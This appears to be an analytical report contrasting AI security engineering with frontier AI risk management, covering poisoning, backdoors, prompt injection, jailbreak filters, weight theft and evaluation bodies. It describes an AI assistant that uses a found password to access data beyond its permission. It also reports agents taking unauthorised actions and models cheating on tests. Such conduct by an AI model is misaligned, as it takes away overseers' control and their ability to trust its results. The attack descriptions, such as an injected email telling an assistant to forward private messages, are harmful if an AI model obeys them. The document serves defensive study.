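**Poisoned training data.** The attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. They may want to make the model worse at everything, change its answer in a few chosen cases, or plant a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer whenever it appears. In the bank's case, a gang could make many odd-looking payments between its own accounts. Because nobody complains, the bank labels the payments honest, and the next version of the detector learns to let similar ones through.

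Systems that keep learning from public input are especially exposed to data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues cite attackers who sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Large language models are also exposed because developers collect training text from many websites. If a published dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker may be able to buy expired domains on the list and replace the pages. The publisher can guard against this by providing a digital fingerprint of each original page, so developers can check that the page they download hasn't changed.

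**Extraction.** An attacker may use a model's answers to learn about the model or its training data. With enough queries, the attacker can sometimes build a copy that performs about as well as the original. The copy can then help with other attacks. Researchers who trained an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter used what they learned from it to get past the real one.

In *membership inference*, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so an unusually small error suggests the record was one of them. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, just learning that someone was in it reveals their diagnosis.

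*Differential privacy* limits this leakage by adding a controlled amount of randomness. In its simplest form, one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number engineers choose. With ε = 1, the factor is at most 2.7. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which would allow a factor of about 330 million on this simple reading. Vassilev and colleagues explain that engineers often choose large values because smaller ones make the results less useful, and that the theoretical limits tend to be too pessimistic. The actual protection is probably better than that figure suggests, but it is hard to say by how much. Differential privacy also does not stop someone from copying the model.

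In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something a language model will read, such as a web page or an email. The victim is often the model's user. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward the user's private messages to the attacker, then send the same email to everyone in the user's address book.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training reduces a model's average error on examples like those it will receive in use. This isn't enough when an attacker chooses the examples. As Qi and colleagues put it, a failure that happens by accident one time in a million might happen every time if an attacker can trigger it.

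*Adversarial training* prepares a model for altered inputs by including them in its training. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method, and Madry and colleagues developed it in 2017 into what is now the standard approach:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The parts are:

- x is an input, such as a payment, and y is the correct label, fraudulent or honest.
- θ stands for the model's weights, and f_θ is the model with those weights.
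- δ is a change the attacker makes to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the defender wants to withstand.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- "max" picks the allowed change that does the most damage to each example.
- E is the average over all the examples.
- "min" picks the weights that make this average of worst cases as small as possible.

Suppose the detector gives a fraudulent payment a 90% chance of being fraud. If the thief lowers the amount, the score falls to 60%, and if the thief also waits until the afternoon, it falls to 20%. A common measure of loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61 for the three versions of the payment. Ordinary training would use the original payment's loss of 0.11, but adversarial training uses the highest loss, 1.61, and adjusts the detector's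 weights to reduce it.

The search for the worst change to each payment has to be repeated as training updates the weights. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The model usually also does somewhat worse on unaltered inputs.

The method's other weakness is Δ, because the defender has to guess in advance what attackers will change. If the bank allows for different amounts and times but thieves start splitting each payment into five, the training may not help. Even within Δ, the search can miss the worst change. Some methods can prove that a model resists certain changes, but Vassilev and colleagues note that they cover only limited changes or are hard to apply to large models.

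### What an attack costs the bank

Suppose the bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Each fraud it misses costs €200. The detector normally catches 95% of the fraudulent payments. Then a gang learns to disguise its payments, and detection falls to 70%. The bank retrains the model on the new pattern, and detection rises to 90%.

| Stage | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Monthly loss |
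|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 95% | 50 | €10,000 |
| After the gang adapts | 70% | 300 | €60,000 |
| After retraining | 90% | 100 | €20,000 |

Retraining saves €40,000 a month, but it may also make the detector stop more honest payments. If each false alarm costs €5 in staff time, retraining still saves the bank money as long as it adds fewer than 8,000 false alarms a month, or about 0.8% of the bank's 999,000 honest payments.

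These decisions are manageable because the loss is countable, bounded and recoverable. Customers report most of the missed frauds, so the bank soon has a fairly good count. If the detector caught nothing, the 1,000 frauds would cost €200,000. More criminals might then join in, but the bank could lower payment limits or block cards while it fixed the problem. It can also refund customers and retrain the model or restore an earlier version. The gang will probably adapt again, and the bank can repeat the process next month with better data.

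### Language models and agents

The security cycle also applies to general-purpose models, but some familiar defences don't work for them. Web developers, for example, have long dealt with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. They prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats that text as a command.

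A language model has no built-in separation between its instructions and the material it reads, because both arrive as a single stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it. Developers can train models to prioritize their real instructions, or can mark outside text as data, but the NCSC points out that these methods impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make. According to the news site The Record, the agency thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly solve the problem.

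The practical response is to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and to limit the damage when it does. This matters most for agents, because they can carry out malicious instructions as well as repeat them. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model handle untrusted material only through a tightly defined interface.

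For example, a company might want an AI agent to pay its invoices. One model reads each invoice and can only fill in a form with a supplier number, an amount and a date. Ordinary software checks the supplier number against an approved list, and a second model, which never sees the invoice, schedules the payment. Text hidden in an invoice couldn't get money sent to a new account, but it could still make the first model enter the wrong amount, so the company would also want a spending cap.

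But this agent can't handle an invoice that contains a reasonable but unusual request. The Record reports that the person who proposed one defence admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Companies buy agents largely for their flexibility, so many will be tempted to give them more access than is wise.

Several organisations now publish guidance on securing AI systems. ETSI's standard, adopted in December 2025, has 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal, and it explicitly includes generative AI. It builds on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, including researchers' demonstrations and real incidents. OWASP, a community of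 software security specialists, maintains a guide, the AI Exchange. ETSI refers readers to the AI Exchange for ten of its principles and to ATLAS's list of protections for five.

These documents serve different purposes. A team could use NIST's taxonomy to name an attack, look in ATLAS for cases of it, and use ETSI's standard to check who in the company should handle it.

### What security engineering does well, and what it takes as given

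The main strength of AI security engineering is that it makes vague worries specific. It turns "someone might hack the model" into a claim about what a particular person with particular access could do, which a tester can try to prove. Researchers in the field are also unusually open about its failures. Vassilev and colleagues state that widely used machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proofs that exist in cryptography, and that many defences are used only because they seem to work.

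But a security team can't tell whether an attacker has stopped a system from doing its job unless somebody has decided what that job is. That decision is easy for the bank's detector. ETSI asks developers to document a system's intended scope and to tell users which uses are prohibited, but it leaves developers to decide which uses those are.

The system also needs an owner who can protect it. ETSI assigns most of its duties to the developer, the company running the system or whoever controls the data. It acknowledges that some of the developer's duties apply less well to open-source models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can publish a security update but can't make them install it.

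The owner also needs rules that separate permitted from forbidden access. The bank's software can enforce a rule that lets a clerk view disputed payments but not change their labels. A rule against "harmful" questions is much harder to enforce, because the same question may be innocent from one person and dangerous from another.

Security engineering partly addresses whether to use a system at all. ETSI requires companies to assess security risks when deciding whether to create one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC goes further, advising that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection. But someone else still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. ETSI leaves that to the company, and Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation because they think the answer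 depends too much on the use.

If the bank's detector blocks honest customers' cards because it learned from poor data, their taxonomy doesn't cover the fault, since no attacker caused it.

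## How does frontier AI risk management differ from AI security engineering?

A frontier developer needs both practices, and the same engineers may do both in one day. For example, they might do security engineering by looking for inputs that get past a model's filters, then do frontier risk management by measuring how much the model would help a novice make a pathogen if it had no filters.

| | AI security engineering | Frontier AI risk management |
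|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The system, its data and its users | The public, including people who never use the system |
| Where the danger comes from | An attacker | An attacker, an authorised user or the model itself |
| What people assess | A weakness in the system | An ability of the model |
| What evidence they have | Mostly past attacks and demonstrations | Mostly tests and forecasts of harms not yet seen |
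| What they decide | What to fix, limit and monitor | Also whether to delay, restrict or not train the model |
| Who bears the loss | Mainly the owner and its users | Mainly outsiders |

Each row has exceptions, but the two practices lead people to do quite different things, for example in testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently gave it models with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI wanted to know what the models could do for someone who had got past the safeguards, rather than how well the safeguards worked. Engineers can't simply block an ability found this way, as they would close a loophole, because useful research may depend on it.

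The evidence differs because a security team can usually study attacks that criminals have carried out or researchers have demonstrated, while the worst frontier harms have no such record. Qi and colleagues argue that engineers can often estimate accident rates from past data because the causes stay fairly stable, whereas attackers keep changing their methods. People who would misuse frontier AI can also adapt, and there are no earlier cases from which to estimate how many will try. The number of attempts a year in the earlier epidemic example was therefore a guess.

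Security engineers sometimes advise against using a system at all, but they usually start after someone has decided to run it. Frontier risk management also covers the decision whether to run it. In 2026 the US government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In both cases, officials were deciding whether customers could have the models.

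The bank with the fraud detector pays for most of its own mistakes, so it has good reason to fix them. Security failures can also hurt outsiders, such as patients whose records leak. But in a catastrophe, a frontier developer's own losses might be tiny compared with the public's, and the law may not make the developer pay for the rest. Qi and colleagues think that an American company that released a model with no safeguards could, with some caveats, be liable for the resulting harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user had bypassed its safeguards, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled best practice against such attacks. Weak defences across the industry could therefore make victims more likely to bear the loss.

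### Five cases

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to hospitals and universities as a research assistant. It can read email, search records and run software.

An attacker could plant web pages in a model's training data so that it recommends a dangerous drug dose whenever a question contains a certain phrase. Security engineering would catch this by checking where the data came from and searching for hidden triggers. A capability test would probably miss it, because the testers wouldn't know the phrase. The poisoning would also become a problem for frontier risk management if the phrase switched off the model's refusal to help with weapons.

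An attacker could email a hospital's AI assistant hidden instructions to send patient records to an outside address. This is an ordinary security problem, and a sensible remedy is to stop the assistant from sending records outside the hospital. The model's general ability hardly matters, because even a model far too weak to concern a frontier risk team could leak every record it can read.

A company needs both practices to deal with a jailbreak that produces help with a chemical weapon. Qi and colleagues argue that a broken safeguard is a security failure even if, as some critics object, the resulting instructions are too naive to be of practical use. They add that studying such failures now prepares developers for more capable models. Both points are right. The security team can find out how easily people get past the safeguard, but the company needs the risk team's estimate of uplift to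 judge whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon. The jailbreak is an embarrassment if the model has little knowledge of chemistry, but if the model could stand in for a specialist, it may be a reason to withdraw the model until the safeguard works.

The model may also exceed its authority when nobody has attacked the system or asked for anything improper. For example, a researcher asks the model to finish an analysis by Friday. It lacks access to one of the datasets, so it finds a colleague's password in an old email and uses it. Security controls could still catch this, because engineers can define the boundary the model crossed, and a login alarm works whether a person or a program enters the password. The security team would then block that means of access, while the risk team would want to know how often the model does this sort of thing, whether it would try to hide it, and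 how much damage a more capable successor could do. Several real incidents in 2026 make those questions urgent.

The two practices differ most clearly when a permitted user plans harm without breaking any control. For example, a biologist with a valid account and a university post spends several months asking an AI assistant why her virus cultures keep failing. She plans to start an epidemic, but a vaccine researcher might ask the same questions. She hasn't stolen a password, disguised a request or manipulated the model, so an engineer who tested every control would find them all working. She has only broken her promise to follow the terms of service, which forbid weapons work.

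Monitoring would help less than one might expect. Suppose 100,000 biologists use the assistant and two of them intend harm. A monitor that flags 90% of dangerous users and 1% of honest ones would flag:

0.9 × 2 ≈ 2 dangerous users

0.01 × 99,998 ≈ 1,000 honest users

Investigators would have to clear about 500 honest biologists for each dangerous one, and the chats alone might not be enough to tell them apart.

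Frontier risk management could catch the problem before release by measuring how much the model helps trained biologists with dangerous work. The company could then restrict that help to laboratories it has checked, train a model without the relevant material, withhold the model, or accept the risk for the sake of the 99,998 honest users. A security team can enforce any of these choices, but it can't work out which is right by inspecting the controls. The harm in the biologist's case comes from a system that works as its developer designed it, whereas something in the system has failed in the cases of the poisoned data, the leaked records, the jailbreak and the borrowed password.

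### Why intent does not mark the boundary

A common rule is that safety concerns accidents and security concerns deliberate harm. Lin and colleagues defend a version of this rule, defining AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" and AI security as its resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations".

The rule is useful for choosing protections. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests at random. If 1,000 people each carelessly make one such request, about ten get an answer, so the filter stops 99% of them. Now suppose one determined person rewords the same request 500 times, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through:

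chance of at least one answer = 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

A filter that works very well against careless use can be almost useless against a persistent attacker. Qi and colleagues therefore want developers to judge safeguards separately under ordinary use and under attack, so that a successful jailbreak doesn't lead people to dismiss a measure that prevents many accidents.

But intent doesn't separate security engineering from frontier risk management, because frontier frameworks cover deliberate misuse. OpenAI's threat scenario for biology begins with terrorists, and Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns a well-funded team that wants to cause a catastrophe. If intent marked the boundary, much of both companies' safety frameworks would count as security policy. Ziosi and colleagues also include foreseeable misuse in the scope of safety risk management, whether or not anyone intends the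 resulting harm.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that others use these terms differently, noting that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted malicious use as a safety risk. They attribute this broad use of "safety" to the field's early concern with protecting humanity from very powerful systems. Their definitions are partly a proposal for how people should use the terms, so differing from current usage doesn't by itself make them wrong.

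The biologist is harder for Lin and colleagues to classify. She doesn't attack any data, algorithm or operation, so she falls outside their formal definition of security. Whether she falls under safety depends on whose intentions count, since she intends the harm but the developer doesn't. In a table of examples, however, they put the intentional misuse of a chatbot to produce disinformation or malicious code under security. That would probably cover the biologist too, but it extends security beyond resisting attacks on the system.

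The rule also fits some security cases poorly. An employee who publishes a model's weights by mistake causes a security failure without intending harm. An AI assistant that finds and uses a password is even harder to classify. Under the rule, this looks like an accident because no person intended it, but protections against random error may not be enough for a model that can look for another way in when the first one fails.

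A more useful test is whether the harm could happen with every control working as designed. Security engineering deals with harms that happen only if a control fails or is missing, while frontier risk management has to deal with severe harms even if every control is in place and working. This test also has a weakness, because after a disaster a developer can always say that a control was missing. It works best before release, when the developer still has to decide which controls to include.

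### The case for managing both together

Qi and colleagues want risk management to cover two objectives explicitly, whatever people call them: preventing a system from harming the world around it, and protecting the system from people who would attack or exploit it. They worry that if nobody names one of these objectives, nobody will be responsible for it.

This has happened with medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues found signs of a similar gap in AI. In Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models, the word "safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. A word count is crude evidence, since researchers can discuss attacks without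 using the word "security". But Qi and colleagues also found that technical reports from several leading developers seldom discussed such attacks systematically.

Specialists on each side can also misjudge a safeguard. Some developers put an invisible watermark in AI-generated text or images that software can later recognise. A determined forger can often remove the mark, for instance by having another program reword the text, so a security specialist might call watermarking a failure. But it can still identify much of the material from people who never try to hide its origin, which is useful against ordinary confusion and spam. Qi and colleagues complain that legislators write watermarking rules suited to this modest purpose and then expect them to stop determined forgers too.

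The two objectives can conflict. Adversarial training can reduce a model's accuracy, so a hospital might have to accept more wrong answers to honest doctors in exchange for fewer successful attacks. If separate teams pursue the two objectives, the hospital may end up with a tradeoff that nobody chose deliberately.

Safety and security can be managed together but still need different treatment. American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security technology, because security details could expose weaknesses in their own systems. Similarly, AI developers can usually publish a method for reducing accidental errors without much danger, but publishing a working jailbreak before a fix exists could help attackers.

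Developers have since adopted part of this advice. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires both protections against misuse and security controls for its most dangerous models. Qi and colleagues' scheme can help a company notice that it has overlooked attackers, but it offers little guidance on how much risk to accept when deciding whether to release a model.

### Is frontier risk just ordinary security?

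Some security practitioners see no need for frontier AI risk management as a separate practice. Qi and colleagues cite the security researcher Joseph Thacker, who treats AI safety as part of AI security. On this view, managing frontier risk is ordinary security work applied to more powerful tools.

Some frontier AI risks are similar to problems that security teams already handle. These teams have long dealt with people who abuse legitimate access, such as a bank clerk who uses her own login to steal. They are also familiar with tools that can do good or harm, such as network-testing software, which can help attackers as well as defenders. Careful sellers of that software check who is buying it. An AI agent that exceeds its authority resembles an untrustworthy employee, and a company can guard against either with limited permissions, logs and approval by a second person.

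The comparison with the clerk has limits. The bank knows what her job is, can check her work against it and can usually recover the money. A frontier developer has no comparable job description for its millions of users, and nobody can reverse an epidemic. A security department could take on these problems, but only by doing frontier risk management. It would need to estimate harm to the public, decide how much is tolerable and have the power to stop a release.

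A department's instructions matter more than its name. If its job is to protect the company, it has little reason to count losses to people outside the company. A company that puts one department in charge of both frontier AI risk management and AI security engineering should therefore explicitly tell it to count those losses.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that developers can't make a model safe against misuse by changing the model alone, because harm depends on context that the model doesn't have. A persuasive email could be honest marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and a model that can't tell which must either refuse both requests or help with both. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, for example in the email services that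 already filter fraudulent messages.

The biologist's case supports them, since nothing in her questions gives her away. Their view is also compatible with managing safety and security together, and Narayanan co-authored Qi and colleagues' paper.

How far outside defences can replace limits on the model depends on the harm. An email service sees huge numbers of attacks and can correct its mistakes within hours. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, but a single failure could be irreversible. An invented example shows what a limit on the model might add. Suppose screening would stop 80% of attempted attacks, the model's refusals would stop 50%, and the two work independently:

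attacks that get through both = 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

Removing the refusals would double the share that gets through, to 20%. But if everyone skilled enough to beat the screening could also beat the refusals, 20% would get through with or without the refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for expert attackers than for novices, whom a model might help most.

Outside defences also take time to build, and the people who build them need to know which dangers to expect. If a developer finds before release that a model can break into a common kind of software, it can delay the release or limit access while others repair the software. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they want testers to focus on giving early warning of new dangers. Even if every safeguard were outside the model, someone would still have to measure the model's abilities and decide when to release it.

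### What the 2025 renamings changed

Two governments renamed their AI testing bodies in 2025. On 14 February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change".

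eWeek instead called the announcement a significant departure from the institute's original goal, in 2023, of exploring all the risks of AI, including social harms. Both descriptions are partly true. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. But he also wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country couldn't afford to ignore this. AISI's later work fits the letter. In 2026 it was still testing frontier models' abilities, and it reported AI agents that had taken unauthorised action during its own tests.

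"Security" in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) new name mostly means national security and protection from crime, whereas in engineering it means protecting the AI system itself. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) warns that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities that could threaten national security if defence agencies use them. AISI does some work on protecting AI systems, such as looking for ways around a model's safeguards. But its best-known tests measure what models can do to the outside world, which makes much of its work frontier risk management.

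The US announced a larger change on 3 June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

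In practice, "demonstrable" can't be limited to harms that have already happened, because the list includes biosecurity, where the evidence still comes mainly from tests. The list does noticeably omit loss of control over a model, which Kyle had still treated as a concern in Britain.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judged in May 2026 that CAISI's core function had remained largely the same. Its stated priorities, however, had shifted towards trade and rivalry. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed five focus areas in a March presentation: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The last two are close to security engineering. None of the five explicitly mentions protecting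 the public from dangerous model capabilities, although CAISI was still testing for them.

Later changes probably affected CAISI more than its 2025 renaming did. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. The documents that accompanied GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. In September, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House had also asked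 the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which critics feared would let politics influence the findings.

The US government now asks leading developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. Semafor reports that the White House presents this as a review of cybersecurity risks and doesn't plan to publish the details. Examining what a model can do before its release is frontier risk management, but outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers also consider biological weapons or loss of control.

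## Where does frontier AI risk management depend on security engineering?

A developer that releases a dangerous model with safeguards assumes that the safeguards work and that nobody can get the model without them. Building those safeguards and keeping them in place is largely security work, as is containing a model while the developer is still finding out what it can do.

### Stolen weights

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* divides current practice into five parts: filtering the training data, further training to make the model behave safely, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. If someone steals the weights, only the data filtering still hinders them, and they may be able to supply the material that was filtered out.

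A release decision therefore includes an estimate of the chance of theft, even if nobody writes it down. In the invented epidemic example, the model adds 40 deaths a year without safeguards and 4 with a safeguard that removes 90% of them, and the developer tolerates 10. Let p be the chance that the weights have leaked to anyone who wants them:

4 × (1 − p) + 40 × p ≤ 10, so p ≤ 1/6, or about 17%

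With a safeguard that removes only 75%, the model already adds 10 deaths a year, which leaves no room for any chance of a leak. The chance also builds up over time, because nobody can recall a leaked file. At 5% a year, it reaches 14% after three years and 19% after four. The release would then exceed the developer's tolerance in the fourth year, although the model hadn't changed. (By then rivals might offer equally capable models, and the leak would matter less.)

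The example assumes that the thief shares the weights. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep them to itself, so the theft wouldn't help novices, though it might help a state a great deal.

The size of a model's weight file makes it harder to steal over a network. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the developer limits traffic leaving the computers that hold it to one megabyte a second, copying the file takes about 23 days, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, though they do little against an employee who can remove a disk.

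Weight security also doesn't stop people from training an imitation on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against this, saying those models weren't yet dangerous enough for it to matter. It said distillation was still a concern for more capable models.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop at each one. It also roughly describes the effort each attacker might make.

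| Level | Attacker that the developer could probably stop | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking organisation in its ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
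| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Developers can use the levels to match security to a threat. If a developer is worried that a science graduate will misuse a model, level 5 would be excessive, since someone who can defeat level 4 has other ways to get a weapon. If the model could shift the balance of power between countries, states have a strong reason to steal it.

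Anthropic matches its security recommendations to capability thresholds. At its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over software updates and outside applications. At its higher weapons threshold and its AI research threshold, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" (security level 4). At the research threshold, it adds that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the company's own chief executive, shouldn't be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe.

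But these are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to them "unilaterally and unconditionally", because one developer can't make the industry safe. An invented example shows why this argument has some force. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and a state has a 20% chance of stealing each one. The thefts are independent, and the state needs only one model:

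all three have weak security: 1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

one developer cuts its own chance to 2%: 1 − (0.98 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 37%

all three cut it to 2%: 1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 6%

One careful developer removes only about a quarter of the danger. But if its model is well ahead of the others, a state can't get an equivalent elsewhere, and the developer's own security cuts the chance that the state gets one from 20% to 2%. The collective argument is therefore weakest for the leading company. It is also weaker for security than for a pause, because a company can improve its security and keep competing, although doing so costs money and can slow down its researchers.

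Anthropic would set the level of security to withstand the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats. A good international agreement could therefore lower the level of security that each company needs.

The question became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic said it had met its research threshold, because its plan for that threshold includes no promise to reach level 4. But Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to discuss, where relevant, whether the company meets the recommended standard, so the next report should address the gap.

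### When the developer publishes the weights

Publishing the weights removes the problem of theft, but also most of the safeguards. In the epidemic example, this is equivalent to setting p to 1. Because the developer can't later close an account or withdraw the file, it has to judge the model by what people could do with it after removing its refusals. If that risk is too high, the developer's remaining options are to remove dangerous abilities before publication, publish a weaker model or keep the weights private.

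Security work continues after a model's weights are released, but much of it moves to whoever runs the model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on tests by the safety company Gray Swan, which found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Within 15 attempts, instructions hidden in material the model read compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, pointed out that a company that hosts an open model on its own needs reasonable behaviour to be built into the model.

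Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In Gray Swan's tests of whether models cheat to get a high score, Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time. An open release also lets outsiders study the model and lets hospitals run it without sending patient records to another company. The developer has to weigh those benefits against the risk before releasing the model, because it can't reverse the decision.

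### Filters and the threshold decision

A customer with an ordinary account can't copy the weights, so the filters around the model matter more. According to Anthropic, as reported by Business Standard, filters that check questions and answers for forbidden content cut the success rate of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

That still leaves about 440 successes. They would hardly affect the release decision if they all produced instructions that anyone could find with a search engine, but a single success that let a novice carry out a serious attack might reverse that decision.

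A developer can make its filters stricter, but they will then block more legitimate requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in the cyber filters for Claude Fable 5, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This margin is larger than in earlier models. The filters should let people debug software and install security updates, but block ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. Professional security testing falls in between, since testers do many of the same things as criminals. Anthropic expected to block much of this work until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

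Choosing the width of the margin is partly a frontier risk management decision, because it depends on how much harm the attacks would do. Engineers can measure how many harmless and harmful requests each setting blocks, but those figures alone don't determine how many honest users the company should turn away to prevent one attack.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

Software companies already share a way to rate how serious a flaw is, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how much damage it could do to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A company with many known flaws can use the scores to help decide which to fix first.

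In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS and describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood.

| Component | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
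|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for only one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from an expert | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
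| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The components combine into an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, because it limits how far the others can lower or raise the rating. For example, a jailbreak that scores 0 for gain and 3 for each of the other three components can't be serious on this scale, because it helps an attacker do only what they could already do. Simply adding the scores would give it 9 points, compared with 4 for a jailbreak that scores 3 for gain, 1 for deployment and 0 for the other two. A jailbreak that scores 0 for gain can still be harmful, but the forum leaves such cases to companies' usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

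The other three components would be familiar to a security engineer: how many things an attack works on, how much skill it takes and how easily someone can find it. Capability gain measures uplift. It also links the rating directly to the threshold decision, because testers often measure a model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards off. A gain of 3 means attackers now have access to roughly the model in those tests, so the developer can no longer rely on the safeguards that justified the release. A gain of 1 might not change the decision.

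Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, had published a similar draft in July. The draft distinguishes expertise in cyberattacks from expertise in getting around a language model's safeguards. A jailbreak may be very useful to an expert hacker but hard for that hacker to reproduce, and a single measure of "difficulty" would obscure this.

In both drafts, the baseline for capability gain moves as technology improves. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. If a jailbreak made a current model find it, the gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The basic CVSS score, by contrast, doesn't fall just because attackers have other ways to do the same damage.

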